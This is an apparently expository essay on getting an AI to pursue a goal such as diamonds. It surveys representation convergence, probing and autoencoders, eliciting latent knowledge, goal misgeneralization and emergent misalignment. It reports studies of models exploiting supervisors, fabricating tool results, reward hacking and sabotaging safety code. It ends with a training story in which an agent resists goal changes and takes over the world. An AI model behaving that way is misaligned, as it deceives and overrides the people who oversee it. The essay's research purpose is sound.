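where P(a) is how often a occurs, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. If "ring" occurs in 1% of passages but in 20% of those that mention diamonds, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3. A network trained on pictures would arrive at the same value if every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either.

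This assumption fails for diamonds, because a photograph of a diamond can look exactly like one of a zirconia. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and add that no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech." As one would expect, longer and more detailed captions agreed better with the pictures they described.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some of the vectors being compared contain thousands of numbers, and with only 1,024 examples, many of those numbers will line up by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match.

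To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, and repeat the comparison many times. They then count as zero any score that shuffled captions often reach. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction removed most of the trend for measures that depend on the overall arrangement of the vectors. For one standard measure, the correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

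*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the paper connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. This score also rises with ability, and it is highly correlated with the score for shared neighbours (0.968). But it still depends heavily on close neighbours, because the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all its links.

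The same paper more usefully separates which items are linked from how long the links are. It gives each shared link a weight of e^(−m/τ), where m is the difference between the logarithms of the link's lengths in the two models, and τ (tau) sets how much difference to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. With this weighting, the average score for shared neighbours fell to 86% of its original value when τ was 1 and 39% when τ was 0.1, so the lengths seem to typically differ by roughly 10 to 20%. In vectors with thousands of numbers, that can be almost as large as the difference between the distances to near and far items.

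Both re-analyses used the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families of language models, which date from 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's strongest models.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their vectors in similar ways, it should be possible to match them by structure alone, as de Blanc tried to do with his corridors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into vectors for use in search engines. They took a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, so that no vector in one set had a known partner in the other. They then trained a translator to meet several conditions:

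- Translated vectors should look like real ones to a second network trained to tell them apart.
- Translating a vector there and back should return roughly the original.
- Passages that are close together in one model should stay close together after translation.

To test the translator, the researchers gave it a vector for a new passage and looked for the closest match to its output among 8,192 vectors from the other model. When the two models came from different base networks, the closest vector belonged to the same passage between 82% and 100% of the time. Pairs with the same base network are weaker evidence, since their vectors nearly always matched without translation. Removing either the round-trip condition or the distance condition reduced the accuracy for one pair from 91% to zero.

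De Blanc's method could confuse diamond with glass because his models were small enough to be symmetrical. Human writing is evidently varied enough that its structure almost determines the right match. This is the best evidence so far that a translation map between two learned models can exist and be found without labels.

The method did much worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on questions and passages from Wikipedia and tested it on medical records, its accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% for models with different base networks. When one of the two models was CLIP, which learned partly from pictures, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unreliable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

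Jha and colleagues translated vectors for whole passages between models that were all trained on text. To use such a translator for a goal term, someone would have to find the part of a vector that concerns diamonds, and one of the two models would have to be a person's model of the world. If both models mistook zirconia for diamond, even a perfect translator would preserve the mistake.

### A shared world or shared data

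Networks could agree with one another because they have all learned the human view of the world from their training data, rather than the structure of the world itself. People took the photographs, chose their subjects and wrote the captions, and much of the text that trains one language model also trains the others. Huh and colleagues mention a related bias, that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people.

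This explanation is partly encouraging for someone who wants an AI to pursue diamonds. "Diamond" is a human word, so a network that has learned the human view is more likely to have a matching concept than one that has found some deeper structure in physics. But the match would then depend on the training data, and it could weaken in a system that learned mostly from factory sensors or its own experiments, even if that system understood diamonds better than people do.

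Tests on other kinds of data could help separate the two explanations, but there are few so far. The shared neighbours also appear between video and text, but people filmed the videos. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers networks that predict the results of actions, which it describes as a largely unexplored case. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) considers recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which nobody composed or described in words. It treats whether networks trained on these recordings converge as an open question.

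Even if representations converged on every kind of data, that wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active for both diamonds and good fakes. It might represent "diamond" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "diamond or good fake" and make none. A second network with the same pattern of activity would match the first perfectly under either reading. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does in a task. For example, we could see whether the network orders a laboratory test when the difference between a diamond and a fake matters.

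### Concepts without a human word

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games, so it offers a test of what a network learns without data from human players. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal vectors for concepts that guided its choice of moves. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already explain well. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

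The grandmasters learned these concepts without having names for them. So a machine can have useful concepts that the best human experts lack, and people can learn at least some of them. Four players are a small sample, and practice alone might explain part of the improvement. Chess is also an easy case for reference, because the 64 squares and the pieces on them are the same for the players and the program.

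The reverse problem is that people can't ask for something they have no concept of. Rane, Ho and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person values, or can value, depends on the concepts she uses. Before the training, a grandmaster could not have asked for one of the kinds of position that AlphaZero distinguishes. If an AI's model divides diamonds into two kinds that no chemist distinguishes, the AI's owner can't say which kind she wants until she learns the difference.

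Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose coining new words to help them communicate. A new word could name a machine concept that people need to learn, or a precise human concept that they want to teach a machine. It should be general enough to use in many situations, but specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers.

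Anyone can check an answer's length by counting its words. A new word for one of two kinds of diamond would be harder to teach, because its users would have to learn it from samples, and those would be as ambiguous as the first stone that anyone called a diamond.

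## Reading a concept out of a trained network

Behavioural tests can suggest that a network has a concept of diamond like ours, but anyone who wants to use that concept as a goal still has to find it among the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as the network runs. In a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, for every word or piece of a word. A readout is a rule that turns such lists into an answer to a question, such as whether a passage is about diamonds.

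### From labelled examples to an intervention

The simplest readout is a linear probe. A researcher collects passages about diamonds and passages about other things, runs the network on all of them, and records the activations h at one layer. The probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in h. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score, h · w. The researcher adjusts w until

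P(diamond) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w))

is close to 1 for the diamond passages and close to 0 for the rest. Another method, difference in means, needs no adjustment, because w is just the average activations for the diamond passages minus the average for the others. Either way, the researcher then tries the readout on new passages, preferably including hard ones about baseball diamonds.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels at the start. It is a small network that learns to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long menu. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*, an encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimizes

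‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use),

where λ sets how strongly to favour short descriptions. The autoencoders they tested have about 131,000 features, with roughly ten active at a time. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. Usually a language model writes a label after reading the passages that activate the feature most.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so the last step after detecting diamonds is an intervention called steering. The researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations, or holds a feature at a high value, and lets the network continue. If the network begins to write about diamonds, that direction or feature affects its output.

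*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 144 labelled examples per concept. Its detection score is roughly how often a passage containing the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

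| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature with its original label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

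Counting words, without using a network, detected concepts almost as well as the probe did. A language model wrote the test passages, and its passages about a given concept probably share distinctive words. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence about what the network itself represents.

The probe was nearly the best at detecting the concept but one of the worst at steering. This can happen if, for example, a network's first activation stores "diamond" mixed with an unrelated quantity, and its second stores only the unrelated quantity. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which leaves "diamond" by itself. But steering by adding the probe's weights to the activations also lowers the second activation, which changes the unrelated quantity.

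Poor labels were part of the reason autoencoders did badly. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the tags that people put on their posts in Stack Exchange forums. For each forum they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, and chose a separate steering strength for each match. On several forums this brought steering close to the level of LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still did better. Removing a filter that selected features likely to affect the model's output made little difference, because features that matched a tag well usually had the right effect without it. This is better evidence that the network uses those features than detection alone.

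Choosing the 50 best matches shows that some features have accurate labels, but it is harder to find an accurately labelled feature for the particular concept a programmer needs. "Diamond" might not have one, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that an autoencoder's features need not be a complete list. Steering also tests what a model writes about, so a feature that fills the text with diamonds could stand for the word, for jewellery in general, or for anything clear and sparkling. A more useful intervention would change the feature in the middle of a story about a stone, then check whether the model now predicts that the stone will scratch glass.

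### Putting activations into words

Newer methods use a language model to read a network's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which researchers insert into the question in place of ordinary words. In one test, the oracles had to recover secret words that other models had learned to hide. An oracle can fail even when the activations contain the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that further training can make an oracle fail to report particular concepts.

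Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement with two models. The first turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English, and the second reconstructs the activations from the English alone. Both learn from how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

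The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In another case, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

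The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective requires the English to mean what it seems to mean, so the two models could in principle use "diamond" as a code for something else. The text stays readable mainly because both models first learn from ordinary summaries of the passages that produced the activations, and are then penalized for drifting too far from that starting point.

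*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses two further doubts. In one experiment it cites, a similar system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at determining what the activations contained. A description can therefore identify an activation without describing its contents. Other researchers found that many tests of these methods can be solved from the conversation alone, and that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's own knowledge instead of the other model's.

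Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests that are harder to pass this way. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so these questions would be a poor test of a stronger model.

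All the scores rose over the first 100 training steps, but with further training the score for historical period fell, even as the recovered activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited room, so details that help recover the activations can displace details useful to a person.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a deeper problem with every method that learns from human answers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor uses the video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will record next. A planner searches for actions that lead to a video people will like.

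Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to model the trick, so its activations probably contain the information that the diamond is gone. The task is to train a readout that answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" from those activations.

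People can label only the cases they understand. In the table, a fooled camera plays a recording of the diamond on its pedestal.

| Diamond | Camera | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | honest | present | present | present |
| stolen | honest | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| present | fooled | present | present | present |
| stolen | fooled | present (wrong) | stolen | present |

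The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

The two readouts give the same answers in the first three rows, so labels from those rows can't distinguish them. They differ only in the last row, where the human label is wrong. If researchers leave such cases out because nobody is sure of them, both readouts fit the data perfectly. If a few are included by accident, the human simulator fits better. A planner that relied on the human simulator would have no reason to avoid fooling the camera.

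More careful labelling helps up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do it.

- **Let the person who plans a trick supply the label.** Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. Someone who exploits flaw number 9 knows what happened, while an observer may never think of it. But a readout could simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100 flaws. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.
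- **Use AI assistants to teach people more.** Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Tricks would remain that nobody could label.
- **Give people the best model of the world that a computer can find.** That model might have no variable for diamonds. People would then have to work out how its variables relate to their own concepts, which is the problem they started with.

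### Penalties for the human simulator

Since the labels don't distinguish the direct translator from the alternatives, researchers have looked for another property that favours it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this search as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a predictor for which the method would fail.

The first idea is to penalize complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person draws conclusions, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each term. But these rules can grow with the predictor, and the model of the person stays the same size. If the predictor works with atoms or quantum fields, a rule for finding people or diamonds in it could be longer than a description of human reasoning.

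A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The direct translator should be fast, because it can often look up a result that the predictor has already calculated. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, even a simple search takes a long time, while simulating a person takes no longer than it would with a smaller predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the first, because a clever choice of training cases might make the person's reasoning slow to simulate.

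A third proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates the video last, so a readout that needs the finished video may be tracking what people will believe rather than whether the diamond is there. Researchers could penalize readouts that depend on such late calculations. This penalty can favor the wrong readout, for example when a thief first hacks the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has calculated the hack, its calculations establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief takes it. A readout that outputs "present" as soon as the calculations establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will often finish before one that reports only whether the diamond is there.

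The direct translator also works with only one predictor. Its answers might depend on whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in another network. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor, and researchers could penalize it for that. But a human simulator could first check that it is connected to the expected predictor, and give nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is easy to add when the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few simple laws would.

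Finally, researchers could compare answers across cases. If two burglaries are almost identical, and the readout reports tampering only in the one where the tampering is visible, something is wrong. A bad readout would then need extra computation to keep its answers consistent. However, it only has to pass the checks that people can carry out, and the computation this takes may not grow with the size of the predictor. According to the report, this argument is far from conclusive.

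The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The readout uses that state like a roll of the dice to choose among stories a person would accept |
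| Penalize a readout that would help another model predict people | A human simulator with its workings scrambled is no help to anyone |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's states are similar | If the predictor stores sentences, adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Limit how many activations the readout can use | Fewer activations may settle what people will believe than what is true |
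| Compress the predictor's state first | The shortest summary may keep only what a person would believe |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The readout hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |

Each of these counterexamples describes one imaginable predictor for which a method fails. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The game's rules are strict because Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works for systems much more capable than people. At the time, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to detect when the model predicts a diamond on camera for an unusual reason.

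### Extending easy answers to every case

Some alignment researchers have asked what would follow if someone solved the problem with a method that had two guarantees. The first, safety, is that the readout is never yes when the true answer is no, though it may be no when the true answer is yes. The second, generalization, is that when the method is given correct answers to a set of easy cases, the readout is yes for at least one case outside that set.

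Each of these guarantees is modest, but together they let researchers extend the readout to more cases. Any new yes must be correct, so researchers can add that case to the easy set and train another readout, using a new predictor if necessary. Counting an answer as yes whenever any readout outputs yes is still safe. As long as researchers can always find a suitable predictor for another round, they can repeat the process until it covers every case.

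This is puzzling because some cases seem to depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, atom by atom. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its molecules now have the wrong handedness to use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness could label thousands of easy cases, such as healthy dogs and diamonds in vaults, and those labels would contain no information about mirror images. If the method still gets both mirror-image cases right, it is unclear where the information about what matters in a dog came from.

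One answer is that the question about the diamond was meant to cover only clear cases, so a readout could return "ambiguous" when someone grinds the diamond to dust. A planner would then choose plans where the answer is clearly yes. The researchers replied that the readout must still identify the ambiguous cases, which also requires knowledge of human values, since the mirrored dog looks perfectly healthy.

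I think the critics have the stronger argument for diamonds. A cautious readout can return "no" for every strange case, which the safety guarantee allows. It then violates the generalization guarantee at some point, but someone guarding a vault doesn't need answers about most strange cases. The reply to the critics is more convincing for "healthy", where a case can be strange without looking strange.

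Another answer is that the argument's assumptions already contained the information. The argument requires a predictor whose calculations a simple rule can turn into the right answers. A strict definition of "simple" may exclude the direct translator, which can be very long when the predictor is large. Such rules are more likely to exist under a looser definition, but they are much harder to identify. And if a simple rule can get the right answer about mirrored dogs from a predictor, that predictor already contains most of the information that seemed to be missing.

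The process might also make little progress in practice. If the first easy set covers 10% of cases, the next round adds 5%, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the process will never cover more than 20%. A slightly imperfect guarantee would also weaken over many rounds. If each round independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that 1,000 rounds are all safe is only about 37%.

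### Learning from a supervisor who is sometimes wrong

Lang and Forré model the supervisor's mistakes instead of trying to remove them. Let λ(ξ) list the features actually present in a course of events ξ, and let ε(o) list the features the supervisor believes were present, based on her observation o. If R gives the value she places on each feature, the true value of the events is λ(ξ) · R, but her rating is ε(o) · R.

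In a version of the vault with two features, "diamond" and "glass copy", suppose she rates three videos:

| What happened | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| diamond (1, 0) | diamond (1, 0) | 10 |
| perfect copy (0, 1) | diamond (1, 0) | 10 |
| chipped copy (0, 1) | copy (0, 1) | 0 |

A learner that matches the ratings to what happened will conclude that a copy is worth about 5, while one that matches them to what she believed will get the correct values, 10 for a diamond and 0 for a copy. The third video is essential, just as the evaluator in their code example had to notice at least one security flaw. In general, her feedback is enough if every list of actual features is a weighted sum of lists she has believed.

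Designers don't know a person's features, but the linear ontology translation that Lang and Forré define can let them use a different set, such as the features of a large network. Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the network's versions of the two lists. It is enough that some linear translation Ψ satisfies

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o).

If the feedback is also sufficient for the network's features, any values that reproduce her ratings will be correct for everything else. Nobody has to calculate Ψ or find the feature for diamonds. This is an advantage over probing, where the whole task is to find that feature.

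The approach also puts the human simulator to use, since ε̂ is a model of what the supervisor believes. But designers still have to make sure that λ̂ describes what really happened. A larger set of features also needs more feedback. Determining all the values of 131,000 features could take 131,000 independent ratings, unless designers can rule out most possibilities in advance. Lang and Forré suggest building both lists from existing large models, and call the proposal preliminary.

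### Experiments with mistaken supervisors

An AI system trained on a supervisor's judgments can learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. The people sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that language models could mislead people who lacked time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

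None of these experiments tested whether a readout would have revealed the truth. Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with language models trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted linear probes to the activations for Alice's questions, then applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's questions and Bob's, and 75% when the new questions were also harder. This is encouraging because the probes could have learned to track whatever the model was about to output. Still, Bob's errors followed simple rules and the models had already learned the right answers, so a theft that relied on a trick no person understands would be a much harder test.

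The 2026 tests by Bazzani and Mossing come closer to ordinary use. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. The researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Someone who read only the answer would be deceived, but descriptions of the activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The scores varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare methods.

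In another test, a black square marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions, then a wrong option in the 31st. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, a second model used the description of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether the square had caused the error. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor any improvement to the method raised the score. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen3-8B would have answered without the square.

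For most of their training, these readouts learned by recovering activations, so a mistaken supervisor could not have taught them to imitate a person's beliefs during that time. To reduce false statements, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalized claims it could show to be false. This improved accuracy, but when they had tried the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A language model judge can also be wrong, and training a readout on its verdicts for long enough could teach the readout to write what the judge will believe.

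## What training on a reward makes an agent pursue

Suppose researchers have good evidence that an AI has a concept of diamond much like ours, and they train it to deliver diamonds by sending it a reward for each one. Whether it then pursues diamonds depends on how the reward changes the network. One of the simplest rules for training on rewards is

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises that probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely in that situation and in any other situation the network handles similarly. The rule includes the size of the reward but not the reason people gave it.

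### Four goals that earn the same reward

Suppose people check each stone with a thermal tester, which measures how quickly heat flows into the stone. Heat flows into diamond far more quickly than into glass or cubic zirconia, so the tester rejects those. But it usually accepts moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that jewellers sell as a diamond substitute. If no moissanite appears in training, an agent that pursues diamonds earns the same reward as one that pursues stones that pass the tester.

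The agent could also learn to pursue a feature of the training setting. If the diamonds always lie in the left-hand tray, an agent that takes stones from that tray earns just as much reward. Or the agent could learn to pursue the reward itself. The table shows when these four goals would lead to different behaviour.

| What the agent pursues | In training | Moissanite is cheaper | Diamonds move to the right tray, glass to the left | The agent can edit the reward |
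|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Delivers diamonds | Delivers diamonds | Delivers diamonds | Delivers diamonds |
| Stones that pass the tester | Delivers diamonds | Delivers moissanite | Delivers diamonds | Delivers diamonds |
| Stones from the left tray | Delivers diamonds | Delivers whatever is in the left tray | Delivers glass | Delivers whatever is in the left tray |
| Reward | Delivers diamonds | Delivers moissanite | Delivers diamonds | Edits the reward |

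More training of the same kind can't separate the four, just as it can't in Arbital's example of the diamond on a plate. Which one the agent ends up with depends on what is easiest for the network to learn, given the concepts it already has.

Adding moissanite to the training stones helps only if it is rewarded correctly. If people still rely on the thermal tester, each piece of moissanite earns a full reward, and training favours "passes the tester" over "diamond" wherever moissanite is easier to get than diamond. A tester that also measures electrical conductivity would reject most moissanite. It might also reject natural blue diamonds, which conduct electricity, so "passes the new tester" would still not mean the same as "diamond".

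### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

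They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal and so earns little reward. The agent that delivers glass from the left-hand tray fits this description. The agent that delivers moissanite does not, because it still earns full reward, and the mistake was made by the people who designed that reward.

Counting coins can hide the failure, since an agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come entirely from dodging monsters and lava.

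Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape, which its training did not rule out. In another game, keys opened chests and only the chests earned rewards. The agent trained where keys were scarce, and when keys later became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

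The CoinRun agent had two parts, a critic that predicted future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right, away from the place the critic rated highest. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Reading this agent's goal from its critic would therefore have given the wrong answer, even with a perfect readout.

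Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

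These agents learned everything from scratch, so they may never have formed a concept of a coin that was separate from its usual position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a reward can fail to create the intended goal than that it will attach to the wrong concept when the agent already has the right one.

### Which concept fine-tuning picks up

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, is closer to the case of an AI with a diamond concept. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

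*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. In the educational version, the user asked for flawed code for a harmless purpose, such as a class on security. The assistant's answers in the training examples were unchanged, so the requests must have caused the difference in what the model learned. Unrequested security flaws fit both "write flawed code" and "harm the person who asked", and the model already had concepts for both. When a teacher requests the flaws, the examples lose most of their support for the harmful reading.

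Helena Casademunt and colleagues tested in 2025 whether researchers can steer this choice by removing a concept during fine-tuning. They first looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. If u is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the list of activations, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

Removing the direction sets the amount of the concept to zero, so the model could improve on the training task only by using something else. The researchers stopped removing the direction after training. With the insecure code, this method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training examples or making the model worse at the task it had trained on. The researchers also used multiple-choice tasks in which an intended cue and an unwanted one appeared together during training.

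To apply this method to diamonds, developers would find the direction that represents "passes the tester" and remove it during training, so that the reward strengthens whatever concepts remain. The experiment is good evidence that the concepts available during training affect what a model learns. But the method requires someone to suspect that the model has the unwanted concept and to find its direction, and the network could hold the same information in another direction.

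A simpler approach is to change how the training task is described. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When an instruction in training said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction may have already made the model answer in Spanish, so training did little to change its usual language.

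Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with rewards later that year. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. When the researchers changed one line of the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

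By the same reasoning, it might be safer to tell an AI in training to deliver anything that passes the tester than to ask it for diamonds and reward it for moissanite. The AI would then learn to satisfy the tester when asked to, and might still deliver diamonds when later asked for diamonds. Nobody has shown that this works for an agent that pursues a physical goal over a long period, and designers can only describe a flaw in the reward if they know about it.

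### Turner's training story

Turner's proposal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* relies on varied training situations. A large model first learns about the world from pictures, text and other data. It then imitates people, some of whom go to diamonds because they want them, which makes the model more likely to form a human-like concept of diamond. Next, designers put the model in a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds.

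The designers also replace the diamond with other things and penalize the robot for approaching them. Turner's list includes a sapphire, five chairs, a small object and a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. These penalties make the robot less likely to learn to pursue gems, shiny things or objects in general. Designers could look at which features a diamond activates in the network, then choose situations in which only the diamond feature distinguishes rewarded approaches from penalized ones. They could even put a label reading "diamond" under the stone to make the feature respond more strongly.

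At this stage the agent doesn't know it is in training, so it can't pretend to care about diamonds to protect some other goal. Training produces what Turner calls a diamond shard, a learned influence on the agent's decisions that becomes active in certain situations. It begins as something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning chess games and solving mazes, but each one ends with a diamond and a reward. Other shards also form, for power, games, human approval and reward. Turner expects the diamond shard to grow most because diamonds are present every time.

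The designers later have the agent choose between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five, penalizing the first choice and rewarding the second. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the agent towards getting as many as it can. Once the agent can think about its own training, it sees that a change in its goals would lead to fewer diamonds and tries to prevent one. Turner's story ends with the AI taking over the world and killing everyone, which counts as success only because the exercise's goal is an AI that pursues diamonds.

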